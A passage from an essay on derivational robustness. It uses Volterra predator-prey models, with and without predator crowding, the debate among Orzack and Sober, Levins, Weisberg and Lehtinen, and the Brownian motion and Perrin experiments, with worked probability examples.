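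He also says that the first failure can happen at a stable equilibrium, and he uses it to reject Weisberg and Reisman's theorem, since negative coupling puts no restriction on *f*. But he compares the slopes of *f* and *p*, whereas the ratio depends on their proportional changes. His own stability condition requires *f*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) to fall as prey increase, so a small dose at a stable equilibrium always lowers the ratio. A large dose could raise it only by moving the populations across a range where the equilibrium would be unstable. A better counterexample has to come from outside his class of models.

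### Predators that hinder one another

In all of Räz's models, the amount a predator eats depends on the number of prey but not on the number of other predators. Räz acknowledges that some ecologists consider this a problem. Real predators may fight, defend territories or scare off one another's prey. Arditi and Ginzburg (1989) note in *Coupling in Predator Prey Dynamics* that such interference makes each predator eat less as predators become more numerous.

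The simplest way to include crowding is to subtract a term *ey*² from the growth of the predators in the original model, so that each one loses more when there are more of them. The equation for the prey stays as it was, with unlimited growth, and the number of predators is still (*a* − *k*)/*b*. The number of prey is now:

*x* = (*c* + *k* + *ey*)/*d*

With the same values as before, and *k* = 0.2 again, the prey respond differently according to the strength of the crowding:

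| Crowding, *e* | Prey without biocide | Prey with biocide | Predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 35 | 10 to 8 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 55 | 10 to 8 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 75 | 10 to 8 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 115 | 10 to 8 |

In the last row, each predator needs enough food to make up for a natural death rate of 0.5 and a loss of 2.0 from crowding. The biocide adds 0.2 to the death rate, but it also removes two predators, which reduces the loss from crowding to 1.6. The survivors therefore need less food than before and can live on fewer prey. The prey decline whenever *e* is greater than *b*. The principle can still fail when prey growth is limited. With a capacity of 100 and *e* = 0.2, the prey fall from 62.5 to 57.5.

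This system is negatively coupled, since predators still reduce the prey and prey feed the predators. It also has a stable equilibrium, so the populations settle at the numbers in the table. Negative coupling alone therefore does not guarantee the Volterra principle.

Ecologists knew this long before philosophers took up the Volterra principle. Barclay and van den Driessche (1977), in *Predator–Prey Models with Added Mortality*, compared several models and concluded that the effect arises mainly because the models leave out predator crowding. With crowding, they found, the prey increase only if predators respond strongly to the density of prey, or if the added mortality is light for the prey compared with the predators. In the numerical example, a larger *b* or a selective poison also brings the increase back. With *e* still at 0.2 and unlimited growth, a spray that kills 5 percent of the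 prey and 20 percent of the predators per month raises the prey from 125 to 130.

A small calculation gives the condition for any smooth model of two species. Suppose that one extra predator lowers the growth rate per head of the prey by *u* and that of the predators by *v*. One extra prey animal raises the growth rate of the predators by *w* and lowers that of the prey by *z*. If a small additional dose Δ*k* hits both species equally, the two populations can hold steady again only if:

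−*z*Δ*x* − *u*Δ*y* = Δ*k*

*w*Δ*x* − *v*Δ*y* = Δ*k*

Solving for the change in the prey gives:

Δ*x* = Δ*k*(*u* − *v*)/(*uw* + *zv*)

The denominator is positive at a stable equilibrium, so the prey increase if *u* is greater than *v*, that is, if an extra predator harms the prey more than it harms the other predators. If predators ignore one another, *v* is zero and the condition holds automatically. All the models that Räz covers have *v* = 0, so they could not have shown that the principle depends on *v*.

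Negative coupling requires only that *u* and *w* be positive. If "other things equal" in Weisberg and Reisman's theorem excludes crowding, as a defender could say, then the theorem fails to cover a common kind of animal behaviour, and its wording doesn't specify how much crowding is too much. An earlier formulation of Weisberg's, as Räz reports it, does better. Its core was that the prey mostly control the growth of the predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the growth of the prey. Predators that lose four times as much to crowding as to natural death, as in the last row of the table, arguably do not satisfy this condition.

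One of the auxiliary assumptions Lehtinen lists for the original model is that crowding does not affect predator growth. Lehtinen writes that the Volterra principle is "somewhat robust" to changing this assumption. In the worked example, the principle holds as long as *e* is less than *b*.

Volterra also considered crowding. Knuuttila and Loettgers describe how he compared the original equations to a mechanical system without friction, which swings forever. He also studied populations in which members of the same species affect one another's growth, and he treated this effect as friction that damps the swings. He thought these models more realistic and called the frictionless ones "probably ideals, which can only approximate the conditions effective in nature". His third law, which became the Volterra principle, can fail in the models with friction on the predators' side.

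A pesticide's effect on the ratio of predators to prey is more robust than its effect on the number of prey. In the last row of the table, the ratio falls from 0.08 to 0.07, and in this model it falls for any value of *e*. Räz left open whether the principle extends to the models that Arditi and Ginzburg proposed, in which consumption depends on the number of prey per predator. The ratio also falls in these models, because the predator population is steady at a certain number of prey per predator, and a higher predator death rate raises that number.

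In these models, a pesticide can reduce the number of prey instead of increasing it. In the extreme case, each predator's intake is proportional to its share of the prey, so the predators together eat the same fraction of the prey however many of them there are. Killing predators then doesn't help the prey, and the pesticide only reduces prey numbers.

### Fish catches and pest outbreaks

D'Ancona's statistics recorded the proportions of different fish in the catch. Both the original model and the model with strong crowding imply that the share of predators rises when fishing stops, even though the number of prey changes in opposite directions in the two models. We therefore cannot use the Adriatic data to determine which model is closer to the truth, or whether stopping the fishing reduced the number of prey. D'Ancona also had the explanation before Volterra had the equations, so deriving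 the shift was not a new prediction. Räz notes that the statistician E. Pearson disputed the data in 1927 on empirical and statistical grounds.

For a farmer, the number of pests matters more than the ratio. In the best-known case, an Australian insect called the cottony cushion scale was destroying California's citrus trees in the 1880s. Growers controlled it by importing the vedalia beetle, an Australian ladybird that eats it. In the 1940s, growers began spraying DDT, which killed the beetles, and the scale came back.

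The outbreak shows that a pesticide used commercially can make a pest worse by killing the pest's enemies. It is a weaker test of the Volterra principle, which concerns a poison that harms both species. If the spray killed most of the beetles but few of the scale insects, the scale insects would also have increased in the model with strong crowding, because mortality for the prey would have been light, which is Barclay and van den Driessche's second condition.

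The models also idealize by including only two species. A spray may kill insects that compete with the pest, and the pest may then increase even if its predators are unharmed. Volterra extended his principle to many species, but Räz explains that the proof requires equal numbers of predator and prey species and excludes any species that is both. An orchard may not meet these conditions. For example, a spider may eat both the pest and the beetles that eat the pest.

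To test the principle against its rival, a field experiment would have to measure how much of the poison reaches each species and follow both past the initial decline. It would also have to add predators to some plots, to see whether crowding slows their growth more than the prey's. None of the models can provide that comparison, because the modeller chooses the values of *b* and *e*.

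## Can robustness confirm the Volterra principle? Orzack and Sober's objection and the replies

An ecologist who knew only models without crowding would have found that the Volterra principle holds when prey have unlimited food, when their food is limited, and when some can hide. Each new derivation would probably have made the ecologist more confident that spraying an orchard increases its pests. Orzack and Sober argued in 1993 that this extra confidence is unreasonable, and defenders of robustness have been replying since.

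### If one model is true, if none is, and if nobody knows

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) took "robust theorem" literally, to mean a statement that every model in a set entails. They asked when such agreement shows that the statement is true. According to Weisberg (2006) in *Robustness Analysis*, they argued that this depends on what we know about the models.

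If we know that at least one model in the set is true, but not which one, the conclusion shared by all the models must be true, because a true model cannot entail anything false. Agreement is useful here because we don't need to find out which model is true.

If we know that all the models in the set are false, their agreement proves nothing, because false assumptions can entail both true and false conclusions. For example, in an orchard where predators strongly hinder one another, every model that omits this crowding is false. These models all entail that the pest increases when the farmer sprays, but it declines.

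Orzack and Sober concluded that agreement among the models also provides no evidence when we do not know whether any of them is true. This is slightly too strong. Someone who gives one model a probability of 0.2 and a rival model 0.3, and finds that both entail the same result, must give that result a probability of at least 0.5. But those probabilities have to come from evidence for the models. A model in which prey have unlimited food, or in which a field holds 212.6 rabbits, has no chance of being literally true, so ecologists nearly always work with models that are all false. Weisberg points out that this is also when people turn to robustness analysis.

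Orzack and Sober called robustness a non-empirical form of confirmation because the procedure examines models and collects no data. They took Levins to be treating robustness as evidence in its own right, separate from observation, because he remarked that nobody could assert his fragile theorem about the rate of increase, *r*, as a biological fact. They objected that what a model entails does not depend on what happens in nature. Lehtinen makes the point in terms of probability. Evidence such as the Adriatic catch figures supports the Volterra principle if it is more likely when the principle is true, and another derivation of the principle does not change how likely the evidence is.

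They also asked what Levins meant by "independent" lies. Two statements are logically independent if the truth of one leaves open whether the other is true. Rival models of one orchard are not independent in this sense, since prey cannot have both limited and unlimited food. Statistical independence concerns the probabilities of errors, but modellers choose their false assumptions deliberately, often from the same textbooks, so it is unclear what the probability of an error would mean.

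Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) later proposed that two auxiliary assumptions are independent if learning that a result follows from the core and one of them should not change a modeller's opinion about whether it follows from the core and the other. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objected that it should change the modeller's opinion, because the core appears in both derivations and success with one auxiliary makes success with the other more likely. In *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, Lehtinen accepted the criticism but replied that robustness can still raise confidence a little without any such condition. High confidence in a result, he argued, requires showing that it does not depend on any false assumption.

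### Levins's answer

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) rejected the division of models into true and false. A useful model has to resemble its target in some ways and differ from it in others, so most models are partly true. He had asked how to find out what follows from the true part.

He wrote *C* for the core that the models share and *V* for the part that varies. If the result follows from *C* with *V*₁, from *C* with *V*₂, and so on, then *C* implies the result whenever any of the *V*s holds. If the *V*s include every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so *C* alone implies the result. For example, either the food supply limits the growth of the prey or it doesn't. If the prey increase in both cases, an ecologist doesn't need to know which one applies to a given orchard.

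This is less of a departure from Orzack and Sober than Levins suggested. If the core is true and the variable parts cover every possibility, then one of the models in the set is true, which is the case where Orzack and Sober had already agreed that robustness works. Levins went further only for sets that leave some possibilities out. He claimed that the more plausible alternatives the *V*s cover, the more confident we can be that *C* implies the result, or at least that it usually does. He thought this might be good biology, though it would not excite a mathematician.

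An invented example shows how one could justify such a "usually". Predators eat a pest in each of 100 orchards. In 60 the pest cannot hide and the predators do not crowd one another, in 25 the pest can hide, and in 15 the predators crowd one another so strongly that spraying reduces the pest. A modeller who has derived the Volterra principle only for prey that cannot hide can expect it to hold in at least 60 orchards. After deriving it for prey that can hide, the modeller can expect it to hold in at least 85. The second derivation raises the minimum only because somebody has counted the orchards of each kind.

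Levins did not think that robustness could replace such work. He wrote that observation enters when the modeller chooses the core and the plausible variable parts, and again when somebody tests the predictions. He described the purpose of the search as finding out "how much we can get away with not knowing, and still understand the system". He also presented the use of several models as a substitute when nobody has a general proof that *C* implies the result. Räz's theorem is such a proof for predators that ignore one another.

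Modellers working from a partial list may all omit the same thing. Another of Levins's examples is relevant here, although he used it to discuss realism. Saying that plants need nutrients is general and realistic. Naming only zinc and magnesium as variables makes the model less realistic, because leaving out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium now implies that they matter less. Similarly, an ecologist who adds a food limit, hiding places and predators that get full, but leaves out crowding, gives the impression of having covered everything important.

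Houkes and Vaesen, following Woodward, describe a trade-off between robustness and completeness. If the list contains every conceivable model of a phenomenon, the models are unlikely to all share any result. The Volterra principle, for example, holds in a long list of models but fails in models where predators crowd one another strongly.

### Weisberg's four steps

Weisberg agreed that Orzack and Sober's argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models and arbitrary consequences. But he thought it does not account for the structure of the sets ecologists actually use and the theorems they draw from them. He divided robustness analysis into four steps.

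1. The theorist examines a varied group of models to see whether they share a result, which Weisberg called the robust property. In his predator-prey models, this was that a general pesticide lowers the ratio of predators to prey.
2. The theorist looks for the structure in the models that produces the result. For the predators and prey, Weisberg took this from a 1979 textbook by the ecologist Jonathan Roughgarden: the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.
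3. The theorist interprets the mathematics as a description of real things. The symbols in the equations now stand for animals being born, eaten and poisoned, and the structure stands for a set of causes.
4. The theorist changes the models slightly to find out what would break the link between the structure and the result. If this step goes well, a list of specific exceptions can replace the vague phrase "other things equal".

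Robustness analysis produces a robust theorem, which is conditional and so does not predict what will happen in any particular orchard. Weisberg said that to make a prediction, the theorist must also know that the core is present in that orchard and that no other cause interferes. Field research is the most reliable way to establish both, and he conceded that robustness analysis is less reliable for either.

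Weisberg's own example shows how much depends on the wording of the second and third steps. He calculates the ratio of predators to prey, but his theorem states that the prey increase and the predators decrease. Under strong crowding, the ratio can fall without both of these changes occurring, and adding crowding in the fourth step would have shown this.

### Low-level confirmation

Weisberg denied that robustness analysis confirms robust theorems. On his account, their support comes from what he called low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a kind of mathematics can adequately represent a kind of phenomenon. He gave the example of a biologist who watches a population grow logistically for 20 generations. The biologist's prediction that this growth will continue may be wrong, because the environment may change. But the biologist can be almost certain that if the population keeps growing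 logistically, the logistic equation will keep describing it well, because people have long used such equations successfully.

According to Weisberg, a theorist who has shown mathematically that the result follows from the structure can therefore claim that a real system with that structure would behave accordingly. On this view, Orzack and Sober were wrong to call the practice non-empirical, because the confirmation comes from past successes in applying the mathematics. But they were right that comparing models does not confirm anything by itself. Another reply from the same year, *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006), calls robustness analysis in that field a tool for something "near enough" to confirmation.

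The case of crowded predators reveals a gap in Weisberg's reply. The equations with crowding belong to the same mathematical framework as the equations without it, and ecologists have as much reason to trust one as the other. Low-level confirmation therefore supports two conditionals equally: if predators ignore one another, the pesticide increases the prey, and if they crowd one another strongly, it reduces the prey. Each conditional includes an auxiliary assumption, but the robust theorem mentions only the core. Trust in differential equations gives no reason to drop the auxiliary assumptions, so the reason has to come from varying them and finding that they make no difference. So either comparing models provides some of the confirmation, which Weisberg denies, or the general theorem has less support than he thought.

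Houkes and Vaesen found a different difficulty, which concerns the scope of low-level confirmation. If it applies to a broad framework, such as all coupled differential equations, the theorist needs a further reason for looking only at Lotka-Volterra models, and the general success of differential equations does not provide one. If it applies specifically to Lotka-Volterra models, evidence that they can represent the predators and prey makes the theorem easier to interpret, but the theorist must have this evidence before comparing any models. Houkes and Vaesen admit that they were not looking for the most charitable reading of Weisberg.

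### The credentials of a family of models

Weisberg also claimed, more boldly, that if sufficiently varied models of a phenomenon all contain the same core, the real phenomenon very likely has a corresponding causal structure. An ecologist who then observes the robust property in nature could infer that the core is probably producing it.

Houkes and Vaesen asked when the theorist chooses the family of models. A theorist who decides beforehand to study only models in which prey feed predators and predators kill prey will necessarily find that structure in all of them, so the structure is only as credible as the evidence that justified the choice. If the theorist instead compares models of every kind, any structure they share might be an accident of which ones were examined, until all conceivable models have been. Some models might also produce the result without sharing any structure with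 the rest, leaving no common core to infer.

They would therefore restrict the robust theorem to the systems that the chosen family of models represents. They illustrated their argument with Lotka-Volterra models of how technological innovations spread. Researchers in that field also vary the models and look for stable results, but the value of those results depends heavily on how credible the models already were for technology.

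This objection seems correct about the core. Varying the hiding places and food supply of prey in a model cannot show that ladybirds control scale insects in a real orchard. But the objection does not settle whether varying the models supports the conditional theorem, which can be true whether or not the core holds anywhere.

Justus (2012), in *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness*, criticized another argument that robustness confirms. Evidence of different kinds usually supports a hypothesis better than more evidence of one kind, and some philosophers had argued that agreement among different models confirms for the same reason. This is hard to maintain, because the Lotka-Volterra equations entail that spraying increases the prey whether or not it does so in any orchard. The derivation is equally likely in both cases, so it is not evidence for either, and adding varied derivations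 does not help if none of them is evidence either way.

### Learning what an ideal reasoner already knows

Orzack and Sober returned to the question with McLoone in 2025, in *The epistemic status of derivational robustness*. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts of confirmation by robustness require the reasoner to learn from a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the world is like.

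The statement "if the core holds, the prey can hide, and the other assumptions hold, then a biocide increases the prey" is such a truth, because it follows from mathematics alone. In standard probability theory every tautology *T* has probability 1. For any hypothesis *H*, the probability after learning *T* is:

*P*(*H* | *T*) = *P*(*H* and *T*)/*P*(*T*) = *P*(*H*)/1 = *P*(*H*)

So learning the derivation does not change any probability. The 2025 argument is broader than the 1993 objection, which concerned the truth of the result, because it applies to any hypothesis, including the robust theorem that Weisberg wanted to defend.

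The calculation depends on logical omniscience, the idealization that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Such a reasoner would know from the start which models yield the Volterra principle. Lehtinen agrees that this reasoner learns nothing from robustness, but he denies that this tells us about ecologists, who have to work out the consequences of their equations one model at a time. He adds that McLoone, Orzack and Sober explicitly invited proposals that depart from standard probability. Their result is itself fragile, in the sense that it assumes logical omniscience and may fail without it.

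The case of Mercury makes it plausible that learning a derivation can matter. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein derived the discrepancy from general relativity, without any new observation of Mercury. Lehtinen cites this as an exceptional case in which a single derivation raises a probability dramatically. But Einstein's derivation connected his theory to an existing observation, whereas a second derivation of the Volterra principle connects slightly different assumptions to a conclusion already derived. The Mercury case therefore shows that logical learning can be rational, but it does not show that comparing models brings in evidence.

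### Lehtinen's two rules

Lehtinen asks how a modeller who is not omniscient should respond to a new derivation. He writes the quantity that changes as *p*(*R* | *X*), where *R* is the result and *X* is one of the assumptions. He uses it to mean roughly how likely the modeller thinks it is that *X* is necessary for deriving *R*. It is not an ordinary conditional probability, which would be undefined for an assumption the modeller knows to be false.

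Under his Derivational Confirmation Rule, the probability that *X* is necessary should rise when a modeller derives *R* from a set of assumptions that includes *X*, provided nobody has derived *R* from that exact set before. Under his Derivational Disconfirmation Rule, that probability should fall when a modeller derives *R* from a set that does not include *X*, and it should fall to zero if earlier derivations of *R* had used *X*.

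Lehtinen applies the rules to prey that can hide. He represents Volterra's derivation as using the core and three auxiliary assumptions, namely that prey cannot take cover, that crowding does not affect the growth of the predators, and that the biocide affects both species proportionally. In a later model, prey can take cover and everything else stays the same. The modeller's confidence that each assumption is necessary changes as follows:

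| Assumption | After Volterra's derivation | After the derivation with cover |
|---|---|---|
| Core: predators reduce prey and prey feed predators | rises | rises again |
| Prey cannot take cover | rises | falls to zero |
| No crowding among predators | rises | rises again |
| Biocide affects both species proportionally | rises | rises again |

The gain for the core depends on the fall in the second row. If nobody had suspected that the lack of cover was producing the result, the modeller would learn almost nothing by removing that assumption. Lehtinen therefore requires that the modeller really suspected at least one of the discharged assumptions beforehand. The gain is larger when the modeller suspected more assumptions, or suspected them more strongly. Each further derivation usually adds less than the one before.

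For example, a modeller who thinks that at most one auxiliary assumption is necessary might give a probability of 0.4 to the core being enough, 0.3 to the result also needing prey that cannot hide, 0.2 to its needing predators that do not crowd, and 0.1 to its needing a biocide that affects both species proportionally. Deriving the result with cover for the prey eliminates the second possibility, and dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.7 raises the probability that the core is enough to 0.57. If the modeller had given only 0.01 to the second possibility and 0.69 to the core being enough, the same derivation would have raised 0.69 to just under 0.70.

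A modeller could add to Volterra's model the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese. The result would still follow, and nobody has used this exact set of assumptions before, so the Derivational Confirmation Rule seems to support both the core and the added assumption. Lehtinen answers this objection with the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's condition that support spreads only to assumptions needed to make the evidence likely. The result follows without the added assumption, so that assumption gets no support and the modeller learns nothing by adding it.

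Lehtinen also claims that critics tacitly accept his first rule. He argues that Harris's objection to the 2010 definition of independence relies on the idea that a derivation with the core should make us more confident that the core will deliver the result again. This is a fair point against Harris, but not against someone who assumes logical omniscience, since on that assumption no derivation changes any expectation.

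The table also shows a weakness. The derivation with cover increases confidence in both the core and the absence of crowding, because both models included them. Lehtinen says this does not make the absence of crowding necessary. The increased confidence in it was still a good warning in this case, because crowding later reversed the result.

His second rule would then have removed the warning too early. With weak crowding, the biocide still increases the prey population. A modeller who derives this no longer needs to assume that predators never crowd one another, so the probability that this assumption is necessary drops to zero. But strong crowding reverses the result, so it still depends on crowding being weak or absent. Because the rules treat an assumption as either necessary or dispensable, what they imply depends on how the modeller words the assumption. To avoid this, the modeller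 would have to work out the result for every strength of crowding.

Lehtinen is more cautious about causes that appear in none of the models. His example is racism in city planning, which was already an explanation for segregation when Schelling introduced his checkerboard model. Deriving segregation without racist planning lowers the probability that such planning is needed to explain it, but not to zero, because two causes may each be sufficient to produce the same pattern.

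### What each side has established

Lehtinen concedes to the critics that the increase his rules allow is only incremental and non-empirical. It concerns which assumptions a derivation needs and does not make the result more probable in the light of direct evidence. He had already granted in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* that Orzack and Sober's argument is correct as long as only direct evidence for the result counts, which leaves open whether indirect evidence can support the result.

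Orzack and Sober therefore showed that agreement among false models does not make their shared result true, and that deriving the result again adds nothing to the observations in its favour. Houkes and Vaesen showed that varying the auxiliaries cannot make the core more credible. So in the case of the Volterra principle, a citrus grower could not have learned from models, however many, what DDT would do to the scale insects.

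The defenders have shown that robustness can support the conditional theorem. A modeller who does not yet know what follows from the equations can reasonably become more confident that the core is enough after deriving the result without an assumption that might have been responsible for it. It is hard to reject this and still accept that a failed derivation should lower confidence. Levins was surely right to become less confident of his claim about *r* when adding a predator to the model reversed it. If a failure would lower his confidence, a success would have to raise it, as long as he assigned consistent probabilities to both outcomes and did not know in advance which he would get.

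The two kinds of outcome can change the probability that the core is enough by very different amounts. In the numerical example, the derivation with cover raised it from 0.40 to 0.57. The calculation with strong crowding then reduced it to zero, because a single exception refutes the claim that the core is enough. An ecologist who wants to learn as much as possible from the next model should therefore choose the auxiliary assumption that seems most likely to break the result. Field observations of predator behavior are a good guide to that choice.

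## Brownian motion: what agreement among independent experiments shows, and whether models inherit it

Philosophers who defend agreement among models often compare it with agreement among experiments, which has settled some disputes. Their favourite example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. For most of the nineteenth century nobody could explain it convincingly, but by about 1913 it had helped persuade nearly all physicists and chemists that atoms are real.

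### Pollen, coal and a fragment of the Sphinx

In June 1827 the botanist Robert Brown was studying how pollen fertilizes plants. In a drop of water, he examined granules from inside the pollen grains of a wildflower, *Clarkia pulchella*. Brown reports in *A brief account of microscopical observations* that the granules changed position, turned over and sometimes bent. He watched them repeatedly until he was satisfied that neither currents in the water nor evaporation caused the motion, and concluded that it belonged to the particles themselves.

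He then tried one material after another. The motion would probably have stopped at some point if one of these explanations had been right:

| What Brown changed | Explanation this counted against |
|---|---|
| Pollen from other plants | Something peculiar to the first plant, whose granules were unusually large |
| Plants dried for up to a century | The life of the plant |
| Crushed leaves instead of pollen | A power of the male organs |
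| Glass, rocks and metals | A power of living matter |
| Tiny water droplets surrounded by oil | Evaporation, or forces between the particles |

Some of these experiments corrected Brown's own ideas. He had hoped to use the motion to identify the male organs of mosses and horsetails, but he accidentally crushed some horsetail seeds and saw many more moving particles. Crushed moss leaves produced them too, so he gave up the test. He found moving particles in coal, London soot, window glass, lava, meteorites and a fragment of the Sphinx, and burning a material first made no difference. He initially failed with wax, resin and sulphur, but *Remarks on Active Molecules* (1829) attributes this to poor preparation, because he had since succeeded with all three.

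Brown's oil experiment, also from 1829, was a response to writers who had attributed the motion to ordinary causes. He shook water containing particles with a larger amount of almond oil, which produced water droplets as small as 1/2000 of an inch across. The smallest would have dried up within a minute in air, but in oil they could last more than an hour. The particles moved as much as before, even when a droplet contained only one.

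This agreement also misled Brown for a while. The smallest particles looked much the same whatever he crushed, so he suspected that they were uniform building blocks, at first of living things and then of minerals too. By 1829 he doubted this. Trying more powders could not have exposed the mistake, because if all solids consisted of self-moving units, every powder would contain moving particles. He had changed the solid many times but had always suspended it in water or a watery fluid.

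Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles. According to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, the motion persisted through these changes but varied with particle size and the liquid's temperature. In the late 1870s a priest named Delsaulx, quoted in *Jean Perrin (1870-1942)*, thought it natural to "ascribe a phenomenon having this universality to some general property of matter". He had in mind the molecular movements that make up heat. In 1905 Einstein worked out how molecules in a liquid would move such particles. The physicist Jean Perrin reviewed the experiments and concluded that the cause had to be "internal movements, characteristic of the fluid state".

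### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Perrin's best-known argument concerns Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 32 grams of oxygen. It is about 6 × 10^23.

One of Perrin's methods relied on the fact that air gets thinner with height. According to the encyclopedia article *Jean Baptiste Perrin*, the concentration of oxygen halves with every five kilometres of altitude. Particles of gamboge, a yellow resin, also become scarcer with height when suspended in water, but over a tiny distance. If they behave like the molecules of a gas, the distance over which their concentration halves is inversely proportional to their weight. Suppose this distance is five thousandths of a millimetre, a billionth of five kilometres. Each particle then weighs a billion times as much as an oxygen molecule, after allowing for buoyancy. If the particle weighs 5.3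 × 10^−14 grams, an oxygen molecule weighs 5.3 × 10^−23 grams, and 32 grams of oxygen contain about 6 × 10^23 molecules.

Perrin assumed that his particles obeyed Stokes's law, a formula for the friction on a small sphere moving through a liquid. According to the Einstein Papers, the edition of Einstein's writings, critics challenged this assumption and he tested it. In 1908 his student Chaudesaigues measured how far suspended particles wander, and the results agreed very well with Einstein's formula, although Henri's earlier results had not.

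By 1913 Perrin had collected thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, and their results agreed. Stegenga's *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) lists Brownian motion, radioactive decay, X-ray diffraction, electrochemistry and the radiation of hot bodies among the phenomena behind this agreement. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in Stegenga and Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), wrote that such agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

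A rough calculation illustrates Salmon's point. A method that measures nothing real and is equally likely to give any order of magnitude from 10^20 to 10^26 would come within a factor of two of 6 × 10^23 about a tenth of the time. If twelve such methods erred independently, they would all come that close about once in a trillion attempts.

Perrin's methods were not completely independent. Dethier's *The Unity of Robustness* points out that Perrin could use wandering granules to measure Avogadro's number only because Einstein had connected the energy of a granule with the average energy of the molecules around it. A mistake in that theory could have spoiled every method that used granules, but it is hard to see why the same mistake would have led to the same wrong number from radioactive decay.

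Stegenga finds Perrin's argument convincing but warns that different kinds of evidence usually conflict, and that philosophers remember the cases where the evidence agreed. In his example, influenza, doctors' experience suggested that the disease spreads only through close contact, while mathematical models and some animal studies suggested that it could also travel through the air. Adding more kinds of evidence had not resolved the question.

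### Three reports and a shared error

The value of agreement depends on how the sources go wrong. Suppose that someone gives a claim a probability of 0.3. Each source is certain to report the claim if it is true, and has a probability of 0.4 of reporting it if it is false. After one report, the probability of the claim is:

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52

If the sources err independently, the chance that three of them all report a false claim is 0.4³, or 0.064. After three reports, the probability is:

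0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.064) = 0.87

Now suppose the sources can share an error, perhaps because they all examine the same contaminated sample. If the claim is false, this error has a 0.3 probability of making every source report the claim anyway. Otherwise, each source errs independently with probability 1/7, which keeps its overall rate of false reports at 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4. The chance that three sources all report a false claim is now 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or about 0.302, so three reports raise the probability that the claim is true only to 0.59.

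| Agreeing reports | Independent errors | With a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.59 |

The probability in the last column never exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.59, however many reports of this kind arrive. Each source is equally reliable in both columns, so checking the sources one at a time would not reveal the shared error. A fourth source with the same error rate of 0.4 but without the shared error would raise the probability from 0.59 to 0.78.

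Biologists made an error of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s, when they reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. As Stegenga and Menon describe, biologists saw it under both light and electron microscopes, and after fixing the bacteria in several ways. Most now think that mesosomes were artefacts of sample preparation.

A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weakness. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn one type of bacterium into another. All six came from tests on the same purified extract. Critics objected that the extract might contain traces of protein, because the chemical tests of the time could miss a protein content of up to 5 percent. The critics had good reason to discount the agreement among the six, but the conclusion was right.

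### What makes sources different enough

Philosophers have often explained the value of varied evidence through probabilistic independence. Branden Fitelson proposed in 2001 that two results are independent with respect to a hypothesis if each supports it equally well whether or not we already know the other. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* reports that two such results, if each supports the hypothesis, support it more strongly together than either does alone. One way to meet Fitelson's condition is for the results to be unrelated whether we assume the hypothesis is true or false. The independent sources in the calculation meet it in this way, but the sources with a shared error do not, because if the claim is false, one report raises the probability of a second from 0.4 to 0.79.

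Stegenga and Menon distinguish this kind of independence from a difference in materials, instruments or theories, which many philosophers had thought sufficient. In their example, a detective has 100 suspects, 50 of them from the town of La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood at the scene. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 30 are blond and 30 have type A blood. Of the others, 20 are blond and 20 have type A blood. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. But only 10 suspects from La Jolla have both features, compared with 20 of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.33. The two features are related among the suspects, even though the tests for hair and blood have nothing in common.

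When two reports are probabilistically independent in Stegenga and Menon's sense, their likelihood ratios multiply. A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the first calculation each report has a ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, so three reports together have a ratio of 15.6. Stegenga and Menon admit that scientists can rarely tell whether their evidence is independent in this sense, although climate scientists and software engineers have tried to measure how often their models and programs err together. They also argue that sources may safely share a theory if it is very well established, as wave optics is.

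Schupbach objects that independence does not explain why the Brownian experiments were convincing. Somebody who has seen dust jiggle in water will be more confident that it will jiggle in alcohol, since the two experiments share almost everything else. If the motion came from a vital force in pollen, seeing it in one kind of pollen would make it more probable in the next. Stegenga and Menon present their conditions as sufficient for a gain in support, so evidence that does not meet them may still be valuable. Schupbach's examples therefore do not refute them, but the strength of the Brownian case remains unexplained.

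In Schupbach's alternative account, a new source has to rule out a rival explanation that the earlier sources did not. The new source should almost certainly give the result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and almost certainly not if the rival is true. It may be very similar to the old sources overall. Window glass, for example, differed from pollen in the way that mattered because it had never been alive.

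Suppose someone who has seen several kinds of pollen move gives a probability of 0.3 to movements in the liquid, 0.4 to a vital force, and 0.3 to other causes that would also move glass. Seeing another kind of pollen move would not change these probabilities, because it would move in all three cases. If glass also moves, the vital force is ruled out, and the probability of movements in the liquid rises to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Schupbach shows that the size of this increase depends on how plausible the rejected explanation was, as it does under Lehtinen's rules, and on how well it fitted the earlier evidence.

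Schupbach counts a vital force and movements in the liquid as rival explanations, even though both could be real, because someone who accepts one no longer needs the other to explain the motion.

This account is a much better fit than independence for what Brown did. Eliminating rival explanations helps only with those that somebody has thought to test, so the account also explains his mistake about building blocks, an idea that none of his powders could rule out.

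### Dethier's case for a single rule

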